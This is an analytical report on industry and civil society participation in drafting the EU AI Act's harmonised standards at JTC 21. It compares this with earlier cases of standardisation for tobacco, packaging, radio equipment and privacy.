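For *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and listed the people who claimed to be involved. It added others whose colleagues had named them in posts, and a small number from sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people listed, 54 worked for corporations, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society. The other 29 presumably include public officials and staff of the standards bodies.

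More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, most of which had one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees there, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one. Together, these five companies held about a tenth of the identified seats. The count alone does not support the Observatory's claim that large technology companies dominate the process, so the Observatory has to rely on what insiders told its researchers about the work.

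The Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership, though several insiders thought the list looked accurate. It also sees no reason to assume that some kinds of members advertise their role more than others. This is doubtful, because a seat on JTC 21 can attract clients to a consultant, while a civil servant gains little by mentioning it online. The method may therefore overstate the share of consultancies and understate that of public authorities.

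The Observatory also examined three mirror committees, using membership lists that the national bodies publish. Euronews reported the corporate shares.

| Committee | Identified members | Corporate interests | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 38%, or 55% with consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | Not given | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | 50% | About 20% | Two people |
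| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

The national lists are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles, and they cover the committees that decide how a country votes. But few national bodies publish such lists, and three committees out of 34 cannot represent the rest. France and the Netherlands have large technology sectors, and the United Kingdom has left the EU, although BSI still takes part in European standardisation. The corporate share in Latvia or Portugal could be quite different.

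### The committee's own questionnaire

The trade unions chair JTC 21's Inclusiveness Task Group, and the consumer organisation ANEC co-chairs it. The group ran a questionnaire for members and experts from 14 to 31 March 2025. It asked about nationality, gender and the interests people represented, and the group would compare the answers with attendance records from plenary meetings (ETUC, 2025). According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), it also covered people's experience of standardisation, the time they could give and their knowledge of the AI Act. Of 195 eligible participants, 146 (75 per cent) answered. This is a high response rate, but ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) warns that representativeness "cannot be fully guaranteed".

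The Ombudsman had asked the Commission how many JTC 21 members represented industry, private consultancies, other private entities, public authorities, civil society and academic institutions. The Commission replied that it held no official statistics, and cited only the combined share of more than half from the questionnaire. Its answer included independents, a category the Ombudsman had not listed, and omitted consultancies.

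### Why the two results differ

The Observatory found 78 people from corporations and consultancies and 65 others. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the groups that the Commission named would have had a majority of 72 to 71. If all 24 had done so, corporations would have held 38 per cent of the seats and everyone else 62 per cent, with the same people on the committee. The Commission did not say how consultants had described themselves. A self-employed consultant might well choose "independent", but an employee of Deloitte, which has several people on the committee, probably would not.

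Consultants are hard to classify because JTC 21 does not require them to declare publicly whose interests they serve. The Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay some of them to speak in countries where the companies have no office. Others may take part to learn the standard before advising clients on it, and neither the questionnaire nor LinkedIn shows which reason applies. Small firms are also hard to classify. The union newsletter lists Small Business Standards, the Annex III organisation for small companies, among the representatives of civil society at a plenary meeting, although it represents businesses.

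Uneven response rates could also explain the difference. If the Observatory's 55 per cent held for all 195 eligible participants, about 107 would be from corporations and consultancies and 88 from elsewhere. If 72 of the 107 (67 per cent) and 74 of the 88 (84 per cent) had answered, the second group would have made up just over half of the replies. A gap of that size in response rates would not be surprising for a questionnaire about inclusiveness from a group that a trade union chairs.

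The size of the committee is uncertain too. If it had more than 200 registered experts, as the European Commission wrote in January 2025, the 143 people the Observatory found were at most 72 per cent of them. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports over 300 experts at the plenary meeting of May 2025 and a further 1,000 or more people on the national mirror committees. The figure of 1,000 is the wrong one to compare with the Observatory's 143, because it includes people who discuss the drafts in their own countries and need not take part in a European working group.

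Attendance varies so much that it is a poor substitute for a membership figure. ETUC counted more than 100 people at the February 2024 plenary, and about 200 registered for the November 2025 plenary.

The two results are therefore compatible, and neither side clearly has a majority. Corporations and consultancies probably make up around half of the members, and corporations alone somewhat less. The Commission had earlier acknowledged an industry majority but seems to have changed its mind because of the questionnaire.

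### Members and drafters

Joining the committee takes an application and perhaps a fee, but drafting the standards takes months of reading and meetings. The Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standardisation. An officer on a national AI committee, who asked for anonymity, said that about twenty people follow the work in practice and "maximum five" write the standards.

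Much of the other testimony is also anonymous. One expert described seeing people from seven countries support the same opinion, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Another said that at some meetings no one else in the room was European. Readers cannot check these accounts or know how typical they are, and people who agree to talk to a campaign group may be more dissatisfied than their colleagues.

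Some witnesses gave their names, and their accounts are more moderate. Dornier had seen an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, said that a draft often starts with an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard comes to that policy, the easier it is for the company to comply. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit organisations, even when those organisations "mobilise everything they can".

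Positions of responsibility are easier to verify. The Observatory looked up the editors of the international texts listed in a CEN and CENELEC overview of AI standards in progress. Seven texts had a named editor, and six of these editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. An editor proposes how to resolve the comments on a draft, and so has far more say over the wording than someone who attends and listens. According to the Observatory, Microsoft employees also regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee has agreed, but usually has time to follow the work closely, and colleagues tend to listen.

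Statements by the standards bodies support the idea that few members draft. In a presentation to the Council of the EU, CEN and CENELEC noted that many of the experts who had joined were new to standards drafting. In October 2025 they asked JTC 21 to have a small group of "already-active experts" finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Neither statement shows who the active members work for. If only one member in ten drafts, the committee's membership could be balanced while companies write nearly all of the text, or mostly corporate while academics write much of it.

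### Societal organisations and their funding

All four Annex III organisations follow the AI standards. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gives their average yearly grants, which cover all their work on standards, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2, on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
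| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Appears to monitor the work without joining technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the Inclusiveness Task Group and takes part in several working groups |

Together this comes to about €4.2 million a year to cover all the sectors in which the EU uses standards. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff on standardisation and between 14 and 17 experts on technical committees, on subjects ranging from face masks and hairdressers' gloves to wind turbines. Before joining a committee, it asks whether the standard directly affects workers, whether it has a suitable expert, and whether it can afford to take part for several years. In its slides, ETUC calls the system "pay to play". A company that must comply with a standard to sell its products can expect a return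 on the cost of sending someone, but a union needs outside money.

Other civil society organisations take part without a guaranteed seat. The Commission names Algorithm Audit, the children's rights organisation 5Rights, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The EU has also funded some experts through action grants and a scheme called StandICT.eu. The Commission says the work on AI standards involves clearly more experts in law and fundamental rights than its other work on product safety. Most product standards would have involved close to none, so that number is easy to exceed.

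Before most of this work had started, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed experts for its discussion paper *Inclusive AI governance* (2023). They described barriers they considered prohibitive for civil society, including the time commitment. A non-profit expert later told the Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

The Commission published an evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 in June 2025. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the evaluation found that EU funding mostly offsets the costs of the Annex III organisations and had grown between 2015 and 2023, and that the organisations had become more active in technical committees. They still had difficulty contributing to international standards and thought fragmented participation at national level reduced their influence in Europe. The evaluation also mentions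 long procedures, the cost of following them, how the standards bodies govern themselves, and a lack of skills and awareness.

Grants can cover most of an organisation's costs and still be too small. The evaluation compares funding with what the organisations spend, so it leaves out the cost of committees they cannot afford to join.

International work makes the shortage worse. JTC 21 uses many texts from ISO and IEC, but the Annex III organisations have no automatic right to join their committees, and Dornier estimated that joining them would require twice the resources. The European Commission still lists balanced participation among the major challenges in its consultation on replacing Regulation 1025/2012. Speakers at a hearing in March 2026 noted industry's strong presence and called for more environmental experts, according to a summary by the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions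 and other groups (EESC, 2026). BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, was more concerned about the Commission's slow citation of finished standards, which raises companies' costs.

### The argument from expertise

The Commission does not see a large industry presence as a problem. It told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". It added that private companies are the main users of harmonised standards because they want the legal certainty that comes with the presumption of conformity. In its view, it therefore seems reasonable for them to take an active part.

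At the plenary in November 2025, Commission representatives attributed the long delays largely to a shortage of technical experts. Removing company engineers would make that shortage worse, and an impractical standard would not help the people it is meant to protect. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who has long worked on European standards, accepted that leaving technical details to standards bodies has some advantage, but objected to letting private organisations make decisions about fundamental rights.

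The argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. Someone who has built a logging system for an AI product knows which events it can record and what that costs. But Article 13 also concerns whether the instructions allow a recruiter or a nurse to use the system properly. Recruiters and nurses are experts on that, while an engineer at the provider may be the least able to notice that an explanation is unclear.

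The argument about users raises a similar difficulty. Providers use a transparency standard to prove that they comply, while deployers, which are often private companies too, use the information that providers give them as a result. The Observatory's count would list both a bank that buys credit-scoring software and the company that sells it as "corporations", although the seller pays for every additional item in the instructions and the bank benefits from it. For a standard on Article 13, separate counts of members who work for providers and for deployers would be more useful than a single count of those who work for companies, but neither the Observatory nor the Commission made that distinction.

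### Earlier surveys and the question of influence

The Observatory cites a 2004 study of ISO in which industry was "clearly the largest stakeholder group" and, together with consultants, made up half of the participants. Academics and researchers made up less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent. JTC 21 has proportionally more academics and civil society members, even by the Observatory's figures, but companies and consultants together make up about the same share. The Observatory says there are no more recent figures for ISO and IEC, although insiders told it that large technology companies are far more dominant there than in JTC 21.

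For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe about their experience of international standard-setting, including whether they managed to influence the outcome. European companies tended to do better, which Büthe and Mattli attributed to how countries organise standardisation at home. A European company usually belongs to a single national body that passes on information early and speaks for the whole country. American companies had to deal with many competing organisations and often learned of a proposal when it was already hard to change. On this account, a company gains more from hearing about a draft early than from sending another person to the meeting. American companies with European subsidiaries can now take part in JTC 21 through the same national bodies.

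The membership of a working group may reveal little about the outcome, as the quality management standard EN 18286 shows. It was the first of the standards requested for the AI Act to go to public enquiry. ETUC reported in November 2025 that Working Group 2 had agreed unanimously on the draft on 14 October. Small Business Standards led the group, and consumer and union experts could take part on equal terms. The draft then failed at public enquiry because too few national bodies voted in favour and those that did represent too small a share of the population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments, and the working group set aside five days in London in March 2026 to go through the disputed ones. CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised text in July.

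The national bodies, and through them the mirror committees, could therefore stop a text that every expert in the working group had accepted. No one could have predicted this from a count of JTC 21's experts. A count of the mirror committees' members would be a better guide, but it would have to cover many more than three committees, and it still would not show which members had persuaded the others.

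Head counts are most informative when a group is almost absent. British civil society organisations have two of the 89 members, so they can hardly attend every discussion and have little chance of shaping the national position unless others agree with them. When a group has a fifth or half of the seats, its share is a poor guide to its influence, because its members may rarely speak or may disagree with each other, as a company selling AI and a company buying it would over the length of the instructions.

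To learn who shaped the transparency requirements, a researcher would have to compare each proposal made to Working Group 4, which drafts the transparency standard, with the final wording. The working group received written comments, its editor replied to them, and dissatisfied members could ask for reconsideration. These records would show whose proposals succeeded, but the committee keeps them confidential.

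## Case histories from earlier sectors

JTC 21 keeps its drafting papers confidential, but much of the history of the ISO committee behind the standards for measuring tar and nicotine is public. In 1998 American cigarette companies settled lawsuits on terms that required them to release internal documents, some of which describe the industry's work on those standards. EU law makes the standards compulsory. Standards for packaging, radio equipment and data protection also had to specify what general duties required, though under other legal arrangements and with quite different results.

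### Tar and nicotine

The EU's 2014 tobacco directive limits each cigarette's emissions to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. Laboratories check this by having a machine smoke the cigarette and measuring what it collects, so the result depends on how the machine smokes. The directive therefore requires them to follow four named ISO standards. Unlike harmonised standards, which companies may choose not to follow, these are mandatory. A manufacturer cannot use another method, and an authority cannot argue that a cigarette which passes the test still breaks the limits.

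*Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products*, a laboratory study, gives the smoking machine's standard settings as one 35-millilitre puff a minute, lasting two seconds. Many filters have tiny ventilation holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves these holes open, but a smoker's lips and fingers cover them. Since 2018 ISO has also had an "intense" regime, which fully blocks the holes and takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds, about three times the volume per minute.

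The World Health Organization also has an intense method. In *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023), RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, applied it to the filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands and compared the results with the ISO figures manufacturers had reported. Tar was 1.7 to 17 times higher, and every brand exceeded the limits for tar and carbon monoxide.

| Brand | Tar reported, ISO method | Tar measured, WHO Intense method |
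|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Prime | 1 mg | 17 mg |
| Karelia S Crème | 3 mg | 30 mg |
| Marlboro Gold | 8 mg | 22 mg |
| Marlboro Red | 10 mg | 28 mg |

Karelia S Crème has less than a third of the tar of Marlboro Red according to the reported figures, but slightly more in the intense machine-smoking test.

The ISO method has defenders. In *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, an article written in 2001, Baker (2014), a scientist at British American Tobacco, rejects the claim that the industry developed the method on its own. Baker points out that a US agency, the Federal Trade Commission, specified the first smoking-machine standard in 1966. The standard was meant to compare cigarettes under identical conditions, and nobody expected the figures to predict what a person inhales, since no two people smoke alike.

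Baker is right about the origin, and the point about smokers also applies to the intense method. But the RIVM figures weaken the argument from comparison, because the order of the brands changes once the filter's ventilation holes are closed. Legislators also attached health limits to a test that was meant only for ranking cigarettes.

### The committee behind the method

ISO's tobacco committee, TC 126, dates from 1968. Much of its technical work has come from CORESTA, a research association that tobacco companies dominate. In the foreword to its smoking-machine standard, ISO (1991) attributes the standard's technical revision to an extensive examination of the machines by CORESTA members. In 1993 a Philip Morris employee estimated that industry made up about 80 per cent of the ISO committee, and recommended that the company do the technical work in CORESTA and then get ISO's endorsement.

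Philip Morris had known since 1988 that the European Community was going to limit tar to 15 milligrams per cigarette, and it assembled a team covering 23 national markets to harmonise the test procedures. A manager wrote in a 1993 memo that Marlboro's measured tar had fallen from about 15.5 milligrams, over the limit, to about 14.5 under the new ISO method, with no change to the cigarette. According to Baker, the national methods had differed by about 10 per cent, and ISO harmonised them in 1991 after many comparisons between laboratories. Both accounts can be true. A common method was reasonable to want, and a company that stood to gain from a particular version of it helped to work out the details.

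Tobacco companies did not always agree on how to measure tar. British American Tobacco sold a cigarette called Barclay with a reported 1 milligram of tar. Its filter had air channels along the sides, which a smoker's lips partly closed, and with the channels blocked it delivered 5 milligrams. Philip Morris protested, and British American Tobacco replied that all ventilated cigarettes give a smoker more tar than the test machine records. This was correct, but both companies sold ventilated cigarettes, so neither had much reason to pursue the point. They argued over the test at ISO meetings from 1985, and by 1989 they had agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for filters like Barclay's and leave the measurement of ordinary ventilated cigarettes unchanged.

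Public bodies had little weight at national level either. NEN's *Commissieplan 2018* (2018), the work plan of the Dutch mirror committee for tobacco, lists nine ordinary members. Two came from public bodies, RIVM and the food safety authority NVWA, and the rest from manufacturers, their associations and one supplier. Government had three of the thirteen votes. If the members could not reach consensus, the Netherlands abstained, so the public side could perhaps block a Dutch vote in favour but had little prospect of securing one against. Direct users had no seat, and the plan gives knowledge of test methods as the reason.

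RIVM left the tobacco committees in 2018, after six years, because the industry's dominance had made it too hard to protect public health there. It would work through the WHO's laboratory network instead, although it still had to use the ISO method when checking whether cigarettes complied with the law. In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2018), the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government called the industry's role in the ISO methods undesirable, welcomed the departure of RIVM and NVWA, and explained that the Netherlands could not change the method alone. Going by the 2017 membership list, the two departures left only companies and their associations as ordinary members.

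### The Dutch lawsuit

In 2018 the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation and fourteen other organisations asked the NVWA to take non-compliant filter cigarettes off the Dutch market. They argued that the limits apply to a cigarette as people smoke it. The NVWA refused, and the Rotterdam court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive's reference to the ISO methods was valid.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2022 (case C-160/20) that the directive was valid. According to its press release on the judgment, *Filter cigarettes* (2022), one objection was that the tobacco industry had helped to write the standards. A WHO treaty obliges governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests. The judges held that the treaty does not forbid all participation by the industry, so its role at ISO could not by itself invalidate the law. They also declined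 to assess the directive against the studies the Dutch court had mentioned, because those studies appeared after the directive was adopted.

The foundation won in part. The EU had never published the ISO standards in its Official Journal, and the Court held that unpublished standards bind companies, which can get them from the national standards bodies, but do not bind the general public. If the ISO methods did not bind the foundation, a national court would have to decide whether the measurements complied with the rest of the directive, using a method suited to a cigarette "consumed as intended".

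The Rotterdam court decided in November 2022 that the ISO method did not comply, because it took too little account of the filter holes that smokers cover. But the court would not replace it with RIVM's method. According to DutchNews.nl (2022), the court said that the Commission had to come up with a suitable method and that until then nobody could guarantee that Dutch filter cigarettes met the limits.

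The food authority and the health ministry appealed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-155/24, Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) lists Philip Morris, British American Tobacco, JT International and a manufacturers' association among the parties on their side. On 21 April 2026 the Court answered the appeal tribunal's questions. The judgment established free public access to such standards but went against the foundation on the cigarettes. According to the Court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), all the parties had in fact had access to the ISO texts, so the foundation could not rely on any other method.

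The foundation had consulted the standards for its lawsuit. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), published on the foundation's news site TabakNee, suggests that someone who had never seen the standards might have more success. The case has gone back to the Dutch tribunal, and the foundation now hopes the directive will be revised.

The old method remains in force because the directive refers to it, but the Commission could act without waiting for a court. The National Committee Against Smoking's French commentary on the ruling, *Cigarette emissions* (2026), notes that the Commission has the power to adapt the methods to scientific progress. It would not need to invent a method, since the intense regime has been an ISO standard since 2018. A revision began in June 2026, according to DIN's project notice *Cigarettes*. The tobacco committee has also become somewhat more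 open. According to ISO, the WHO and a health campaign alliance now have liaison status there, as do CORESTA and the European Commission.

### A better result from the same industry

The Dutch committee's plan also lists a standard on the fire hazard from cigarettes left burning on beds and sofas. In 2008 the Commission required that no more than a quarter of the cigarettes in a test sample burn along their whole length. In 2011 it accepted two standards, EN ISO 12863, which describes the test, and EN 16156, which sets the safety requirement. NEN lists the RIVM scientist as the Dutch expert in a joint working group of ISO's tobacco and fire committees on the subject.

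It is hard to say how many lives the rule has saved, because smoking declined over the same years. But its test looks far sounder than the one for tar. Officials had decided what result they wanted before CEN adopted the texts, and fire specialists shared the work with tobacco specialists. The test also resembles the danger, since a cigarette that goes out by itself on layers of filter paper will probably go out on a mattress more often than one that doesn't, and it is difficult to design a cigarette that goes out only on the paper.

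Both cases required industry expertise. The tar committee could decide what its measurement meant, while the people who worked on fire safety had to meet a target that someone else had set.

### Packaging

*European Parliament and Council Directive 94/62/EC* (1994) required manufacturers to keep the weight and volume of packaging to the minimum adequate for safety, hygiene and consumer acceptance. They also had to make packaging suitable for reuse or for recovery, such as recycling or composting, and minimise its hazardous substances. CEN wrote six standards detailing these requirements. According to BSI's *Packaging requirements for the use of European standards*, the umbrella standard, EN 13427, sets out requirements and a procedure for suppliers. The other five cover individual requirements.

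The five European packaging standards are a useful test of two ways to write a standard. An outcome standard states a result that the product must reach, and an inspector can test a sample to check. A procedural standard states the steps a company must take and the records it must keep, and an inspector reads the file. The European Commission had to decide which of the five to cite, and its *Commission Decision of 28 June 2001* (2001) accepted one in full.

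| Standard | What a supplier has to do | Commission's decision in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 13428, prevention | Go through ten criteria and identify what stops the packaging from being lighter or smaller | Cited, except for the duty on hazardous substances |
| EN 13429, reuse | Assess whether the packaging can go round again | Not cited |
| EN 13430, recycling | Assess how much of the packaging is recyclable | Not cited |
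| EN 13431, energy recovery | Calculate whether burning the packaging yields more energy than it takes | Not cited |
| EN 13432, composting | Pass laboratory tests of biodegradation and disintegration | Cited in full |

Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher, summarises several of these requirements. The composting standard is the clearest outcome standard in the family. It requires, among other things, that the material break down by 90 per cent within six months, which a laboratory can check without asking the supplier for an explanation.

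EN 13428, on prevention, lists ten criteria for packaging, including product protection, transport and consumer acceptance. The supplier identifies which criterion the packaging would first fail to meet if it were made any smaller, and records the finding. A perfume maker could decide that customers would not accept a smaller box and record its reasoning, while another company sold the same perfume in a box half the size, and both would have followed the standard. An inspector can ask whether the reasoning is plausible, but the standard sets no maximum size to check the box against.

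The Commission cited most of EN 13428 and refused EN 13431, although that standard contains a formula, so it was not simply rejecting procedures and accepting results. The Commission and most governments thought CEN's work was heading in the right direction. The decision shows that officials could examine a family of standards clause by clause and accept only part of it. Restricted citation is therefore an old tool, already in use fourteen years before the James Elliott case reached the Court.

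CEN revised the texts and approved the new umbrella standard on 5 May 2004, according to the Slovenian edition, CEN's *SIST EN 13427:2004* (2004). In 2005, when the law had been in force for ten years, the Commission cited the whole family of standards, including the revised prevention standard, whose core was procedural.

The legislators later settled much of the detail themselves. In December 2024 the EU adopted a regulation to replace the packaging directive. It grades packaging by how much of it is recyclable, with 70 per cent as the lowest passing grade, and limits the empty space in parcels to half the volume. Suppliers no longer choose these outcomes. The change took three decades, during which companies learned what was feasible and governments lost patience with requirements that inspectors could hardly enforce.

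### Radio equipment

The EU directive on radio equipment covers devices that communicate by radio, including phones, routers, smart watches and baby monitors. In 2022 the Commission activated three of its requirements for various connected devices. The devices must not harm the network, they must have safeguards for users' personal data and privacy, and those that handle money must have features that protect against fraud. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards. The work took longer than planned, so the Commission moved the requirements' starting date from August 2024 to August 2025, much as the legislators later did for the AI Act.

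JTC 13, the CEN and CENELEC committee on cybersecurity and data protection, wrote EN 18031 in three parts, one for each of the Radio Equipment Directive's cybersecurity requirements. The standard combines procedural and outcome requirements. Manufacturers use decision trees to determine whether a device needs a given protection, such as access control or secure updates, and whether the version they chose is adequate. They record their reasons, and an assessor reviews them and tests the device.

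On 28 January 2025 the Commission adopted Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138, which cited all three parts of EN 18031, the cybersecurity standard for radio equipment, with restrictions. The standard allows devices that let the user go without a password. The Commission left that clause unchanged but decided that such devices get no presumption of conformity from the standard. It also withheld the presumption from toys and childcare devices that lack access control for parents or guardians, and from payment equipment that relies on only one of the listed update safeguards. It excluded the passages headed "rationale" and "guidance", which explain the requirements but are not requirements themselves.

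A manufacturer can still sell a device that falls under a restriction, but under the radio directive it has to prove compliance through an independent assessor. Manufacturers could avoid that cost and delay by requiring a password. The Commission had therefore changed the practical meaning of the standard in a few lines, six months before the rules applied, without sending the text back to the committee.

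The AI Act also anticipates restrictions on standards. Under Article 43, a provider of a biometric system may need an outside assessor for the restricted part of a standard. The Commission could also use a restriction to address a hiring tool that is less accurate for older applicants. It could cite a transparency standard but withhold the presumption of conformity from any provider that reports a single accuracy figure while knowing that accuracy differs by age group.

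The restriction would be weaker for most high-risk uses in the AI Act's Annex III, including hiring, than for baby monitors, because the provider can assess its own system whether or not a standard exists. The provider would lose the presumption of conformity, which matters in a dispute with an authority, but would not have to pay an assessor. The Commission could also use the restriction only to rule out the single figure, not to say which breakdown to publish instead.

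### Privacy by design

In January 2015 the Commission asked the European standards organisations to write standards for managing privacy and data protection in the design of security technologies, such as video surveillance. This was an early attempt to have engineers write down what a fundamental right requires of a product. The main result, EN 17529, appeared in 2022. It applies to all sectors and sets requirements for how manufacturers and service providers build data protection into their development work.

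In the meantime, the EU had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 25 obliges organisations to provide data protection "by design and by default". The GDPR does not use harmonised standards in the way the AI Act does, so a company that follows EN 17529 gets no presumption that it complies with Article 25. It may use an approved certification scheme as part of its proof. The national data protection authorities, who sit together on the European Data Protection Board, adopted their own guidelines on Article 25 in 2020, two years before the standard was ready.

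EN 17529 is therefore the exception among these cases, because authorities and courts, not the standard, decide what the duty means. The standard can still help a company organise its work. It has caused no major public dispute, probably because it has so little legal effect.

Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that a standard can encourage good practice but cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because whether someone has violated a right depends on the context and a judge has to decide it. They also wrote that the EU had never used harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Six months later, the Commission cited the part of EN 18031 on personal data and privacy as a harmonised standard.

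That citation shows where their argument needs qualifying, but does not refute it. A tester can check whether a baby monitor encrypts its video and requires a password. Both features protect privacy, and neither depends much on who the family is. But a data protection authority would want to know the circumstances before judging whether the manufacturer has a good enough reason to store the recordings. Standards can cover the part of a right that depends on a device's features, while the rest remains a legal judgement.

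Similarly, a transparency standard can establish whether an instruction manual reports error rates by age group, and in which units, but it is much harder to establish in advance that a particular recruiter had enough information to disregard a hiring tool's score.

### What carries over to AI documentation

Cases like these are weak evidence of how often industry-led drafting goes wrong, because disputed standards leave behind judgments, decisions and press coverage, while standards that work leave almost none. Most of the EU's thousands of harmonised standards never reach a court. A fair test would compare a random sample of them with the purposes of their laws. Büthe and Mattli's survey covered many standards, but it asked companies whether they had got what they wanted, not whether the public had.

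The cases can show how a standard comes to fall short of its law. In the tobacco and radio cases, the clause that mattered looked like a minor technical setting, such as whether to cover the holes in a filter or whether a user may skip a password. An outsider reading the standard might easily miss it. The people most likely to notice were the product's makers and independent testers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts the AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" with the EU's rules on boats, which state the maximum noise in decibels. A numerical limit makes it easier to see whether a standard serves its law, as with the limit on nickel release. But the tobacco limits were also numerical, and the drafters of the test still had great influence over which cigarettes met them. Adding numbers to Article 13 of the AI Act would therefore help only if someone other than the providers also had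 a say in how to measure them.

Any performance figure in a provider's instructions has nearly the same problem. An accuracy score depends on the test data, the settings and what counts as an error. If a standard fixes these, providers will know them in advance and can prepare their systems for them, as cigarette makers did with ventilated filters. If it leaves them open, each provider can choose conditions that suit its product, and a buyer can't compare two tools. It is probably better to fix the conditions, make them resemble actual use, and revise them often. For cigarettes, the EU fixed the conditions but neglected to make them resemble actual smoking or revise them often.

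The legal position is better than it was for tobacco, because an authority can rebut the presumption that a harmonised standard creates. A foundation like the Dutch one could present its own measurements of a hiring tool, and the authority would not have to disregard them for using a different method. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a standard's citation, whereas changing the cigarette test requires amending the legal act that names it.

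The membership of the committees differs too. Smokers had no seat on the Dutch tobacco committee and lacked the expertise to judge a smoking machine. Many recipients of AI documentation are companies with their own engineers and lawyers, such as a bank that buys credit-scoring software or a firm that builds a product on someone else's model. They have a commercial interest in good information and can join a mirror committee. The Barclay dispute suggests that this interest has limits, however. Philip Morris attacked a trick that put it at a disadvantage but not the flaw that benefited both companies. Similarly, a company that sells a product built on another firm's model may want detailed documentation from its supplier but short instructions for its own customers.

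Independent measurement is harder to transfer to AI. People outside the tobacco industry know how far the official figures fell short because RIVM could obtain the cigarettes and smoke them in its own laboratory. An institute with access to a hiring tool could likewise count its errors. But it could not check much of the information that Annexes XI and XII require about general-purpose models, such as how the developer obtained the training data or how much computing power and energy the training used, because only the provider has those records. An outsider might estimate the energy, but the estimate would be less conclusive than RIVM's tar measurements.

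Documentation of this kind resembles the packaging file more than the cigarette test, because authorities receive a company's account of itself and decide whether it is plausible. The packaging rules show that a standard can improve such an account by specifying its contents, but an inspector also needs something to compare it with, which for packaging might be a rival's smaller box. For a model's training data, it would have to be the provider's own logs or another provider's documentation in the same format, and under Article 53 only the authorities are entitled to ask for the full documentation.

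## The drafting record of the AI Act's standards

JTC 21's drafts become available when they reach public enquiry, and the Commission has described some of its objections to them. These documents show which ideas entered the standards, but seldom who proposed them. The dispute over quality management is the best documented, because a finished international standard already existed and the Commission rejected it. JTC 21 first treated transparency as one chapter of a broad framework, and the text on it was still a draft in November 2026.

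### ISO/IEC 42001 and the meaning of risk

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, ISO and IEC published requirements in 2025 for the bodies that certify companies against it. If the standard had counted as proof of compliance with the AI Act's quality management requirements (Article 17), certified companies would have had little left to do in Europe. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer a focus on "best practice rather than enforceable requirements".

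The obstacle was the definition of "risk". ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which in a management standard means uncertainty about whether the organisation will reach its objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For example, a company might sell a tool that wrongly rejects one qualified job applicant in ten. If applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, few will sue, so the risk to the company is small, but the risk to applicants is the same whether or not they sue.

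ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess the consequences of their AI for individuals and society, and to consider the results when they assess their own risks. The European Commission still ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17, because it found "foundational differences" in the understanding of risk and in the purpose of the management systems each requires. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

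CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines 30 terms relating to management systems. It takes 24 of them from ISO or IEC documents and changes 14 of those, including "quality". ISO treats quality as a matter of degree and includes what customers expect. In the draft, a product has quality if it fulfils regulatory requirements, and a note adds that customers' expectations do not count. The definition therefore does not support a bank that wants fuller instructions from its software supplier, unless the law already entitles the bank to them.

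The draft also separates two kinds of risk that ISO/IEC 42001 combines. One clause covers risks to the functioning of the quality management system, and another, in the chapter on making the product, covers risks from the AI. JTC 21 revised this draft after the enquiry, so the published wording may differ.

Later drafts use the same idea of harm. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to enquiry in May 2026, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights, and the committee's draft on logging repeats this definition. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these, and a company's lost revenue does not count. On this point, the Commission's reading of the law prevailed over the international text.

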